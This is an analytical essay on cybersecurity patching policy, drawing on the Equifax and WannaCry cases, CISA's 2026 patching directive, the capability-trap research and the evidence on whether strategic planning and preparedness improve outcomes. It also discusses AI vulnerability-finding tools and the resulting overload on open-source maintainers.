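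- On March 7, the maintainers of Struts, a component that many companies use to build websites, disclosed a severe flaw and published a patch.
- On March 8, the US government warned Equifax about it.
- On March 9, Equifax's security staff emailed the warning to more than 400 people and told those responsible for affected systems to patch them within 48 hours.
- On March 15, the security staff scanned the company's systems and found no vulnerable copy of Struts.
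- On May 13, attackers used the flaw to get into a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records.
- On July 29, Equifax renewed an expired certificate on a device that inspected network traffic. The device started working again, and staff noticed the attack.

The email never reached the developer who knew that the dispute website used Struts, because that person was not on the mailing list. The scan did not find Struts because it did not search the folder where the website kept it. Equifax had no complete list of its systems and their software to check the scan's result against.

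The attackers entered Equifax's network 67 days after the patch came out. Even an organization that took 43 days to patch, the median Verizon reported, would have closed the hole in April. Equifax's staff reacted to the warning much faster than that, but they did not know where to install the patch, so a deadline of 24 hours instead of 48 would not have helped.

This strongly supports making a list of systems before an emergency, but it is weaker support for strategy in general. An internal audit in 2015 had already found that Equifax lacked such a list and had more than 8,500 unpatched flaws. Two years later, Equifax had solved neither problem. Organizations evidently don't always fix the weaknesses they identify, just as they don't always install published patches.

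After the breach, Equifax fired a senior executive for failing to forward the March 9 email. The executive was one of more than 400 recipients, and nobody had told him to forward it.

### WannaCry and the National Health Service

On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry spread by itself between Windows computers around the world, locking their files and demanding payment. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that ran hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS), along with about 600 family doctors' practices and other organizations. The NHS canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

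The UK's National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, investigated how this had happened. In 2014 the health department and the Cabinet Office had written to trusts telling them to plan to move off old systems such as Windows XP. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw WannaCry used on March 14, 2017, about two months before the attack. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, told trusts to install it on March 17 and again on April 28. But the health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed this advice.

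NHS Digital knew that security was poor. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it could not make them improve.

Most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so trusts could have patched them without replacing anything. The auditors also concluded that better-managed firewalls between trusts and the internet would have protected even unpatched computers. Some scanners and other medical equipment were harder to fix, because the software was built in and trusts depended on the manufacturer to update it.

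The health department had a plan for responding to a cyberattack, with roles for national and local bodies, but had not tested it locally. When WannaCry struck, it was unclear who should lead the response. Some trusts reported the attack to the police, others to different parts of the NHS. Many had switched off their email to protect themselves, so staff used their own phones and WhatsApp. That evening, a security researcher stopped the program from spreading by registering a web address that the program checked before locking a computer. Otherwise, the disruption would probably have been much worse.

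Both main camps can cite this case. Trusts could have avoided infection through this flaw by following the March instruction, which required no new strategy. But national officials had sent instructions for three years without finding out who followed them, and a third or fourth letter would probably have had little effect. The officials needed information from the trusts and some power over them.

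### A federal plan for choosing patches

CISA tried to solve some of these problems in advance with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which it issued on June 10, 2026, the week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI. The directive is the one with the three-day deadline, and it amounts to a plan for patching. Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing security updates based on risk* reprints most of the text. Agencies have to answer four questions about each flaw on each machine:

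- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can strangers reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding a target to breaking in?
- Would a successful attack give total control of the software, or only partial control?

The answers allow 16 combinations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out the deadline for each. They reduce to five groups:

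| Deadline | Flaws it covers |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | In the catalog and gives total control, on a machine that is exposed or by an attack that can be automated |
| 3 days | Exposed and automatable, and either in the catalog with partial control or outside it with total control |
| 14 days | All other flaws in the catalog; flaws outside it on exposed machines that are either automatable or give total control, but not both |
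| 60 days | Outside the catalog, and either exposed with no other risk factor or automatable on a machine that is not exposed |
| Next major upgrade | Outside the catalog, not exposed and not automatable |

If total control counts as a "yes", the deadline is always three days when there are three or more yes answers. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a summary from a company that sells software for finding flaws, wrongly gives three days for any flaw in the catalog that allows total control. The official table gives 14 days for such a flaw if the machine is not exposed and attackers cannot automate the attack.

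The directive sensibly sets different deadlines for a public booking page and an internal menu screen. But none of its four questions is about what the machine does, so a hospital would still need its own ranking to patch intensive care systems before those in the canteen.

### The PHP flaws, worked through

Suppose our hospital follows the directive, though only civilian federal agencies have to. On the evening of Monday, October 26, CISA added two PHP flaws to the catalog and gave agencies until Thursday to patch them (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*).

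The first answer is therefore yes, and so is the second, because the booking page is on the internet. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*, reported that the flaws could let hackers take control of web servers without a password. That counts as total control, so the third answer is also yes, and the hospital has three days whether or not attackers can automate the attack. It must also check whether somebody has already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder.

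The hospital could take the page off the internet, which changes one answer to no. If attackers cannot automate the attack, the deadline then moves from 3 days to 14. If they can, it stays at 3 days because three answers are still yes. An attacker already inside the network could still use the flaw against the server, so the short deadline makes sense even if it seems harsh on a hospital that has canceled its online bookings.

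CISA was also late to add these flaws to the catalog, listing them six days after they caused alarm worldwide on Tuesday, October 20. Greig reports that several experts had found ways to exploit them by that Sunday. Before the listing, the hospital's deadline would have been three days if attackers could automate the attack and 14 if they could not. A hospital that acted only on flaws in the catalog would not have started until Monday night.

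CISA publishes answers to three of the questions, but not for every flaw. According to VulnCheck, which sells such answers, only 45.8% of cataloged flaws in the wider public database have them. Agencies must work out the rest themselves. They must also find out which of their machines are exposed, since only they can know. The directive requires them to label every machine that outsiders can reach and record its owner, type and use. Equifax lacked such a list, and federal agencies may lack parts of theirs. Greig notes that it was unclear how many government systems used PHP.

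### Whether three days is possible

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analyzed, 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* wrongly presents this as a finding about federal agencies in general.

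Suppose our hospital has 10,000 unrepaired flaws, counting each machine separately, and an urgent repair takes half an hour. Four engineers working eight hours a day could make 192 repairs in three days. If 1% of the flaws fell due at the same time, they would have 100 repairs to make and could finish on time. At 2% they would have 200, and would miss the three-day deadline even if they did nothing else. So a small error in CISA's estimate could determine whether they finish on time, and these figures don't include any time spent waiting for approval.

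Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that agencies could meet the deadline, and that CISA had avoided a 24-hour deadline to make sure of that. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog, was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet it. He expects three-day deadlines to be common. His employer, the security company runZero, counted 31 catalog entries that already had three-day deadlines in June.

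Security Magazine published an objection closer to the Australian findings, that patching a large organization depends on a series of teams to check for side effects, arrange downtime and sometimes satisfy regulators. A three-day limit does not shorten that process, though approving some outages in advance would.

Postponing 60% of flaws may save less work than it seems to. The deferred flaws are outside the catalog and on machines that are not publicly accessible. CISA's earlier directives set no deadlines for fixing them, so agencies save time only if their own policies had required faster repairs.

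### What earlier directives achieved

An April 2019 directive covered only systems on the internet and gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days for the next most severe group. The November 2021 directive created the KEV catalog and covered listed flaws on any machine. Its standard deadline was two weeks, or six months for flaws entered in the public database before 2021. CISA could set a shorter deadline when the danger was grave.

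Fixes for the PHP flaws on our hospital's booking page would have been due in about two weeks under either of the older standard deadlines. The 2026 directive allows less than a quarter of that time and adds the check for intruders. Its deadlines also vary among listed flaws, so the fix for a listed flaw on an internal machine can still be due in 14 days.

CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed flaws in the catalog nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. This is encouraging but does not isolate the directive's effect, since engineers would probably hurry to fix flaws under attack anyway. A better test would compare agencies with similar organizations that had no such order, before and after 2021, though it would still measure the speed of repairs and not the number of break-ins. Less evidence is available about the 2019 directive.

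The 2021 directive did not penalize agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA relied on reports from the agencies and had to summarize their progress for senior officials every year.

### No compliance figures yet

FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that approves cloud services, says agencies had until August 7 to update their policies and must meet the new deadlines from December 7, 2026. Cloud providers that need more time can keep their approval until March 7, 2027 if they follow a corrective plan. As of December 5, there are no public figures on how many agencies are ready. CISA must report on agencies' progress by the end of each fiscal year, so the first report to cover a substantial period under the new deadlines may not appear until September 2027.

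The closest evidence comes from a different directive, which required agencies to adopt secure settings for their cloud software by June 2025. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all the required settings. In February 2026, 78 still had not. The missing settings included a second login check and blocks on outdated login methods, which are among the most familiar fixes in security.

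These numbers could make agencies look less secure than they are, because an agency that missed a single setting counted as a failure. The inspector general who produced them blamed the failures on CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. Federal law requires agencies to comply, but CISA can do little to those that don't. CISA is somewhat better placed than NHS Digital was before WannaCry, because it scans agencies' public systems and receives data on their flaws, so it can at least see which agencies have fallen behind.

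CISA has to use data to reassess the deadlines every fiscal year. If many agencies miss them, it will need to know why before it changes anything. An agency that missed a three-day deadline because it had too few engineers might need money or more time. An agency that spent two of the three days looking for someone to approve an outage would probably miss a longer deadline too.

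## Whether urgent repairs crowd out lasting improvement

An agency about to miss a three-day deadline can sometimes meet it by having its engineers work late. But if every month brings another emergency, they may never find time for work that would make later deadlines easier to meet, such as listing the agency's systems or arranging outages in advance. Supporters of strategy-first governance expect this to happen at any organization that always patches first. Their best argument is the capability trap, an idea from research on factories and engineering departments.

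### How working harder can backfire

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) is based on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. It begins with how much a team gets done, which depends on the hours it works and its capability, meaning how much it produces per hour.

Suppose our hospital's engineers fall behind on patches. If the director presses them to work harder and they stay late, they will install more patches that week. They could instead improve how they work, for example by writing a program that tests the booking system automatically after each patch. This would speed up every later patch, but it might take weeks to write and would not shorten today's queue. In industry, simple processes take months to improve and complex ones can take years.

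Engineers under pressure can work late for only so long before they start taking shortcuts. They put off the test program and stop updating the list of servers. This works at first, because the list is still mostly accurate. Months later they overlook a server or patch the wrong one, and each repair takes longer. They fall further behind and have even less time to update the list. Improvement can also build on itself, because a team with better methods finishes sooner and can spend the time it saves on further improvements.

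Managers find the trap hard to see because the harm comes late. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager demands more output and gets the equivalent of six extra hours a week from each worker, two from shorter breaks and four from skipped training and improvement work. The manager sees only that output rose, decides that the staff had been slacking, and applies more pressure the next time. Equifax also seems to have blamed a person for a fault in the process when it fired an executive for not forwarding an email. Companies also tend to promote people who rescue failing projects. Repenning and Sterman's paper takes its title from an engineer at a car company who complained that nobody got credit for preventing the failures.

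### When a temporary overload becomes permanent

Repenning (2001) modeled part of this argument mathematically in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*. Firefighting here means the unplanned reassignment of engineers to problems they discovered late.

The imaginary company in the model launches one product a year, and each product takes two years to develop. In the first year, engineers do early work such as finding out what customers want. In the second, they design and test the product. The same engineers always have early work to do on one product and design work on another, and they put design first because its deadline is closer. A real project manager explained this priority by saying that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch".

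Skipping early work causes more design mistakes a year later. If *f* is the share of the early work that engineers finished, the chance that a design task for that product goes wrong is

*p* = *a* + *b*(1 − *f*)

where *a* covers mistakes that early work cannot prevent and *b* covers those it can. Engineers redo each failed task until it passes, so *D* design tasks take an average of *D*/(1 − *p*) attempts. If the company can complete *K* tasks a year, and the next product needs *C* early tasks, the share of early work that gets done this time is

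(*K* − *D*/(1 − *p*)) / *C*

or 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range.

In the case Repenning plots, a company that finishes 60% of its early work one year finishes about 70% the next, almost 95% the year after and eventually all of it. A company that finishes 40% finishes only about 25% the next year and eventually none. The tipping point between recovery and decline is somewhere between 40% and 60%.

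A temporary overload can push a healthy company past this point. Repenning simulated a company that did nearly all its early work, then increased its workload for one year before returning it to normal. The company recovered from a 20% increase but never recovered from a 25% increase.

The tipping point exists only if the company has enough engineers to cope when it does the early work but too few when it skips that work. A company with enough engineers for either situation always recovers, and one with too few for either always declines. In between, the busier the engineers are, the smaller the shock the company can absorb. Repenning therefore advises managers to keep some engineers' time free and warns against cutting staff in the hope of forcing people to be efficient.

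The figures of 20% and 25% depend on the numbers Repenning chose, so they do not show how large an overload our hospital could survive. The model also assumes that managers never protect early work from a deadline, which is what supporters of strategy want them to do. The result is still worrying, because the rise in repair work that Qualys recorded was much larger than 25% and lasted for years.

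### Two companies that got out

In 1991 the chemical company DuPont compared its maintenance with that of the best firms in its industry. It spent 10% to 30% more per dollar of plant value, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman trace this kind of problem to the cost cuts that followed the 1973 oil crisis. Managers had to repair broken equipment, so they cut preventive maintenance instead. As more equipment broke, they moved mechanics from preventive maintenance to repairs, which caused still more breakdowns.

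A DuPont team turned a computer model of the problem into a role-playing game. Players who skipped maintenance kept costs low for a while, but then had more and more breakdowns. Those who invested in maintenance did worse at first and better later. About 1,200 people had played by the end of 1992. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the program and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.

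BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the game in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had learned from the game to expect this and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team also spent two weeks and $5,000 on stopping the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. This was the kind of small win Weick recommended. Team members had known how to do it for eight years, but the staff had been too busy, or thought they were.

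These cases show that organizations can escape the cycle of urgent repairs, but probably not how often they do. Managers decided which DuPont plants joined the program, and the plants that joined may have had better managers to begin with. The Lima figures come largely from conference papers by people involved in the work. BP also announced in 1996 that it would close the Lima refinery, which may have motivated the employees who stayed as much as the game did.

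A refinery that stops a pump for maintenance loses some production, but a hospital that takes engineers off patching for six months to work on lasting improvements leaves known flaws open to attackers. A single break-in could do more harm than the improvements prevent. The hospital also cannot reduce the number of flaws that vendors put in their software.

### Nurses who fixed the problem and moved on

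Our hospital's wards may have the same trouble as its server room. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) reported on 239 hours spent watching 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which were chosen for their excellent nursing. The nurses ran into 194 failures, of which 28 were errors and 166 were what the researchers called problems, such as missing medicines, missing information or broken equipment.

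In 93% of the problems, nurses did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. One night nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, which may have left that unit short. In the other 7%, nurses went further, but the researchers counted any attempt to draw attention to the problem, even just telling a manager.

Lack of time was part of the reason. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift to these failures, and those who stayed late usually did so without pay. But telling someone the linen has run out takes about a minute. Seven of the nine nurses who discussed working around obstacles said they found it gratifying, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone. One said nurses on the ward used to suggest changes but had stopped because no one seemed to listen.

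This complicates the case for protecting planning time. An engineer who finds a server missing from the hospital's list can patch the server and leave the list wrong, even with time to correct it. Giving engineers 20 free days a month would not change this if managers ignored the problems engineers reported. Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers spend part of every shift on the ward, make it safe to admit mistakes, and act on suggestions. They did not test whether this worked, and they did a third of their observation at one small hospital. Still, nurses at badly run hospitals would probably report fewer problems.

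### An example with 40 flaws a week

An example with invented numbers shows how long a team can put off improvement. A security team has 100 hours a week. Each week brings 40 new flaws, and an old backlog means there is always more to fix. The team's fixes per hour eventually settle at 0.02 times its weekly improvement hours, and each week the rate closes 5% of the remaining gap to that level. With no improvement hours, the rate falls by 5% a week.

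If the team spends *I* of its 100 hours a week on improvement, in the long run it fixes 0.02 × *I* × (100 − *I*) flaws a week. To keep up with 40 flaws a week, it needs to spend about 28 hours on improvement and the other 72 on repair, at about 0.55 fixes an hour.

Then an emergency comes, and the team moves all 28 hours to repair. Output jumps from 40 fixes a week to about 55.

| Week | Fixes that week | Total fixes so far | Total if the team had kept improving |
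|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 40 |
| 7 | 41 | 334 | 280 |
| 14 | 28 | 566 | 560 |
| 26 | 15 | 814 | 1,040 |

Output falls back to 40 fixes a week after six to seven weeks, and total fixes fall behind after about 14 weeks. By then, the team is in the trap, because going back to 28 hours of improvement in week 15 would immediately cut its output from about 27 fixes a week to 20, while 40 flaws kept arriving each week. A manager who looked only at that week's figures would probably cancel the improvement work.

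Even a short emergency can reduce later fixes. A team that ended one after four weeks would have made 45 extra fixes, but it would return to its old schedule with weaker capability and eventually lose about 148 later fixes, roughly three for each early one. That trade may be worthwhile if attackers were using those 45 flaws that month, but not if the fixes could have waited.

If the team instead raised improvement to 50 hours, it would at first complete only 28 fixes a week, returning to 40 after about 16 weeks and approaching 50 fixes a week in the long run. Its total would not overtake the original schedule's until about week 39. Before then, it would have left up to 90 more flaws unrepaired, which a hospital under attack may not be able to tolerate.

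A team that barely keeps up is especially fragile if it always repairs first and improves only in the time left over. Suppose it needs exactly the 28 hours and one week brings 45 flaws instead of 40. The extra repairs take about nine hours from improvement, so every repair is slightly slower the next week, which leaves even less time for improvement. The damage grows so slowly that it might go unnoticed for months, but after about eight months the team has no improvement time left and can no longer keep up. A few spare hours a week would have prevented this.

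Whether to put repair ahead of improvement depends on how long the emergency lasts. Moving everyone to repair can make sense for a few weeks. But some security experts expect a dangerous period of one to seven years, and nobody should plan to get through that by cancelling improvement. The threshold also depends on how fast capability fades. If it fell by 1% a week instead of 5%, a team doing only repairs would fall behind in total fixes only after about 69 weeks. The factory studies don't include a rate for security teams. Our hospital could learn something about its own rate by recording how many hours a typical patch takes and checking whether that number rises when it postpones improvement.

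### Whether AI tools offer a way out

Supporters of hardening can reply that AI will raise repair capacity enough to avoid the trap. In the example, if a tool doubled the team's fixes per hour, the team could keep up with 40 flaws while spending 11 hours a week on improvement. Even if it spent no time on improvement, its output would take about 20 weeks to fall to 40 fixes. But if AI also doubled the number of flaws, the team would again need 28 hours of improvement a week.

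Some companies have greatly increased their repairs. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks' latest release included over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) shows how much a developer can repair in its own systems. These companies pay their engineers and can order them to drop other work. Anthropic also benefits from good news about its models.

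Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have had a harder time. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by the end of November and could confirm patches for 629, or about 12%. The true share may be higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much gloomier, counting 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record and only 217 marked as fixed. That comparison is unfair to both maintainers and Anthropic because, as VulnCheck itself noted in September, Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings to the projects concerned. Cornelißen (2026) also argues in *Glasswing* that some of VulnCheck's criticism is based on a misreading of the figures.

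Much of the delay comes before anyone writes a patch. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) says that maintainers need hours or days to assess each report, and that the fix is usually quick once they have confirmed the flaw. The curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, according to VulnCheck.

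Suppose a maintainer spends four hours assessing a report and one hour fixing the flaw. An AI tool that wrote perfect patches instantly would cut the total from five hours to four, so the maintainer could handle only 25% more reports. A tool that halved assessment time would help more, cutting the total to three hours.

Better reports can add to the load, because maintainers can no longer dismiss them quickly. Early in 2026, curl received so many worthless AI-written reports that it stopped paying for reports. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, the quality then improved, but Stenberg warned that the "avalanche" of good reports would worsen overload for projects that don't get more maintainers. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects ranked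 burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

Human help with checking seems to make a difference. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and its owner Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. Seven researchers confirmed each flaw and worked out a solution before contacting the maintainers, spending about two days on each project. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 reported in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) that maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws by November 15. This is much better than 12%, although six well-known projects are not typical of the 680. Only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release, so users could install fixes for about one in seven of the 99 flaws.

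AI-written patches also need checking. Sean Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* reports that seven automated systems in the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted and patched 11 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Atkinson notes that engineers still have to test each patch before release. Today's models are stronger, but 1Password's low success rate with complicated fixes suggests that their patches still need checking.

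Our hospital mostly installs patches that others write, so it would benefit less from AI that writes them. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes another Linux Foundation survey, of 308 people who work on security. Their most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), ahead of lack of time (22%). An AI agent that tested each patch on a copy of the booking system could help with both. In the same survey, 43% of teams with somebody assigned to AI threats fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of teams without. Better-funded teams are more likely to have such a person, so the role may explain only part of the difference.

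The large number of new flaws may be less threatening than it looks. FIRST, an association of security response teams, expects about 66,000 new entries in the public catalog in 2026. But only about 7% of this year's disclosures are known to be under attack or have a substantial chance of being attacked, and the number that organizations urgently need to patch has stayed nearly flat. Atkinson accepts this and concludes that the ability to tell which flaws matter is the scarce resource. In April, the US office that analyzes catalog entries stopped trying to analyze everything promptly and put flaws under attack first. It did so because it had fallen behind, even though its staff had processed 45% more entries in 2025 than in any earlier year.

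Some of this year's work should also be temporary. A commenter on Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* describes the surge as a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and predicts that clearing them now will save developers from emergencies later. If so, clearing the backlog is a lasting improvement, and the overload will end when the old bugs run out. But AI is also helping programmers add new code. In the OpenSSF survey, 60% said that AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their software, and 58% said they were releasing code faster than security reviewers could check it.

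## Whether plans made in advance help in a crisis

Protecting planning time from urgent repairs makes sense only if the plans turn out to be useful. Our hospital might give up 20 days of patching a month to decide which systems matter most and who may shut them down. If staff then ignored the plan during an attack, the hospital would have left flaws unpatched without any benefit. Researchers have studied planning in ordinary years much more than in emergencies, so the best measurements come from organizations that were not in crisis.

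### Planning in ordinary years

Strategic planning usually means analyzing an organization and its surroundings, setting goals and choosing how to reach them. In *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, George, Walker and Monster (2019) combined 31 studies that compared planning with performance in companies and public bodies. The studies covered an average of 278 organizations each and supplied 87 correlations. The average correlation was 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.27), on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. It was about the same for companies as for public bodies, and inside the United States as outside it.

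That is a modest relationship. Squaring 0.23 gives about 0.05, so differences in planning would account for roughly 5% of the differences in performance.

Planning was linked most strongly with effectiveness, which means achieving the organization's goals, and much more weakly with efficiency. For American companies in single-survey studies, the researchers' model implies that formal planning has a correlation of 0.42 with effectiveness but only 0.06 with efficiency. A strategy might therefore help our hospital secure intensive care before the canteen, but it probably would not help its engineers install more patches per hour.

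Even 0.23 may be too high. Most of the studies took their measures of planning and performance from the same source, usually a survey, and managers who are proud of their plans may also overrate their results. Studies that used several sources found a weaker link. One statistical test suggested that journals had published too few disappointing results, though another did not. Successful organizations can also afford more planners, so good performance may lead to planning instead of the other way around. George and colleagues call the relationship an "impact" but ask for studies that could show causation, such as comparisons of public bodies before and after a reform made them plan. They found no studies of several organizations planning together, which is what a hospital, its suppliers and a national security agency would have to do.

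Hamann, Halw and Guenther's later *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (2022) also found a positive correlation, across 183 samples. TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023) presents the correlation's stability over the years as proof that planning is worthwhile in turbulent times. But that stability does not show what happens inside an organization during an emergency.

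### When technology changes quickly

*Accelerating Adaptive Processes* (Eisenhardt and Tabrizi, 1995) compared two ways computer companies in the early 1990s tried to develop products faster while the technology kept changing. Compression treats development as a known series of steps and shortens it, for example by bringing in suppliers early, using computer-aided design and overlapping the steps. The experiential approach is for work whose steps nobody knows in advance. The team builds several versions, tests them heavily and reviews its progress often, under a powerful leader and with members from different departments.

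In Eisenhardt and Tabrizi's data on 72 projects from around the world, the experiential approach made development faster, while compression did so only in mature parts of the industry. Neither planning nor rewarding people for meeting the schedule sped projects up.

At our hospital, updating office laptops is a mature process, so engineers can automate it and overlap the steps. Supervising AI agents is new, and a detailed two-year plan for it would be mostly guesswork. The hospital would learn more by letting an agent reschedule appointments at one clinic, reading its records every week and adjusting what it may do before adding a second clinic.

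These results do not really contradict the research on strategic planning, because Eisenhardt and Tabrizi measured speed, and a team can build the wrong thing quickly. The fast projects also had frequent milestones and a clear leader, both of which supporters of strategy want. Eisenhardt's earlier study of eight microcomputer companies, *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), found that fast decision makers used more information than slow ones, considered more alternatives and tied their strategic decisions to tactical plans. Because the study covered only eight companies, it can suggest an explanation but offers little evidence to confirm it.

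A failed prototype costs a computer company some money, but a failed experiment with an AI agent could make a patient miss an urgent appointment. A hospital can experiment as freely as that company only on a copy of its systems, or on tasks where staff can easily undo a mistake.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusual chance to compare preparation with results. In October 2019, just before it began, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. The index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, as well as their health systems, compliance with international norms, and political and economic risks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

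Early in the coronavirus pandemic, wealthy countries that had scored better for preparedness tended to do worse. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 of them by cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of May 15, 2020. New Zealand did best, although it had shared 35th place in the preparedness index. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th.

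Some of the recovery data behind this ranking were poor, including an impossible rate of 124% for New Zealand and a rate below 1% for the United Kingdom. But the two top scorers also did badly on deaths alone, with the United States 29th and the United Kingdom 33rd, so the bad recovery data alone do not explain the result.

In Goldschmidt (2022), *The Global Health Security Index*, the relationship between countries' preparedness scores and their deaths depended on the date of the comparison. Among the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, those with higher scores had more deaths per person early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed (−0.55).

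Well-prepared countries may also have looked worse because they counted their dead more carefully. And they tend to be rich countries with many old people, whom COVID-19 was far more likely to kill. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries.

To account for undercounting, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. To account for age, they calculated how many people each country would have lost if its residents had died of COVID-19 at the same rates as Americans of the same age. They then divided the country's excess deaths by that number. If that number was 10,000 and the country had 5,000 excess deaths, its ratio would be 0.5.

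Before the age correction, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. After the correction, it was −0.39, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. After adjusting for national income, a score five points higher was associated with an excess-death ratio 0.21 lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37).

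This result depends heavily on which estimate of excess deaths is right. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center in Seattle. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. For countries with low index scores, the institute's estimates were generally two to three times the World Health Organization's, and many of these countries lack the death records needed to determine which is right. The researchers argue that the other two sources rely too much on official counts, which is plausible. But three of the eight researchers worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

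*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. Countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. Splitting the countries into two groups makes any real effect harder to detect. Still, much of what the index measures seems to be the general advantage of being a rich, well-run country.

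The index covers much more than plans, so its total is weak evidence about planning itself. Ledesma and colleagues also tested its parts. Countries with better emergency planning had somewhat lower death ratios, but the link was only just significant after adjusting for income. Neither having a national emergency plan nor practicing it was clearly linked to fewer deaths by itself. The estimated benefit of practice was larger than that of planning but much more uncertain, so the data do not show that exercises are useless. Government effectiveness correlated far more strongly with a country's death ratio (−0.60) than any of these did.

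### A plan for the wrong pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), by its chair, Baroness Hallett, rejected the widespread belief that the United Kingdom was among the best-prepared countries in the world. The country's second place in the index had matched that belief.

British officials planned around "reasonable worst-case scenarios", each standing for a group of dangers. They had two for infectious disease. In the 2019 version, pandemic influenza would kill 820,000 people, and any other new disease would kill 200. The second figure came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which never became a pandemic, so officials had no scenario for a widespread new disease other than flu.

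They also assumed that they could not stop a pandemic from spreading and planned mainly to cope with the sick and the dead. The country had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly. According to Hallett, the government "virtually abandoned" its only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, the first time it faced a pandemic.

Rehearsal did not fix the UK's pandemic plan. In 2016 the government held a three-day exercise called Cygnus, which simulated a severe flu pandemic. The conclusion was that the country could not cope with one, but officials failed to act on the lessons (The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*). They also kept the findings from local governments, according to Peters in the local government magazine The MJ. Because officials had planned for flu, they had never practiced mass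 testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns before 2020 (City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*).

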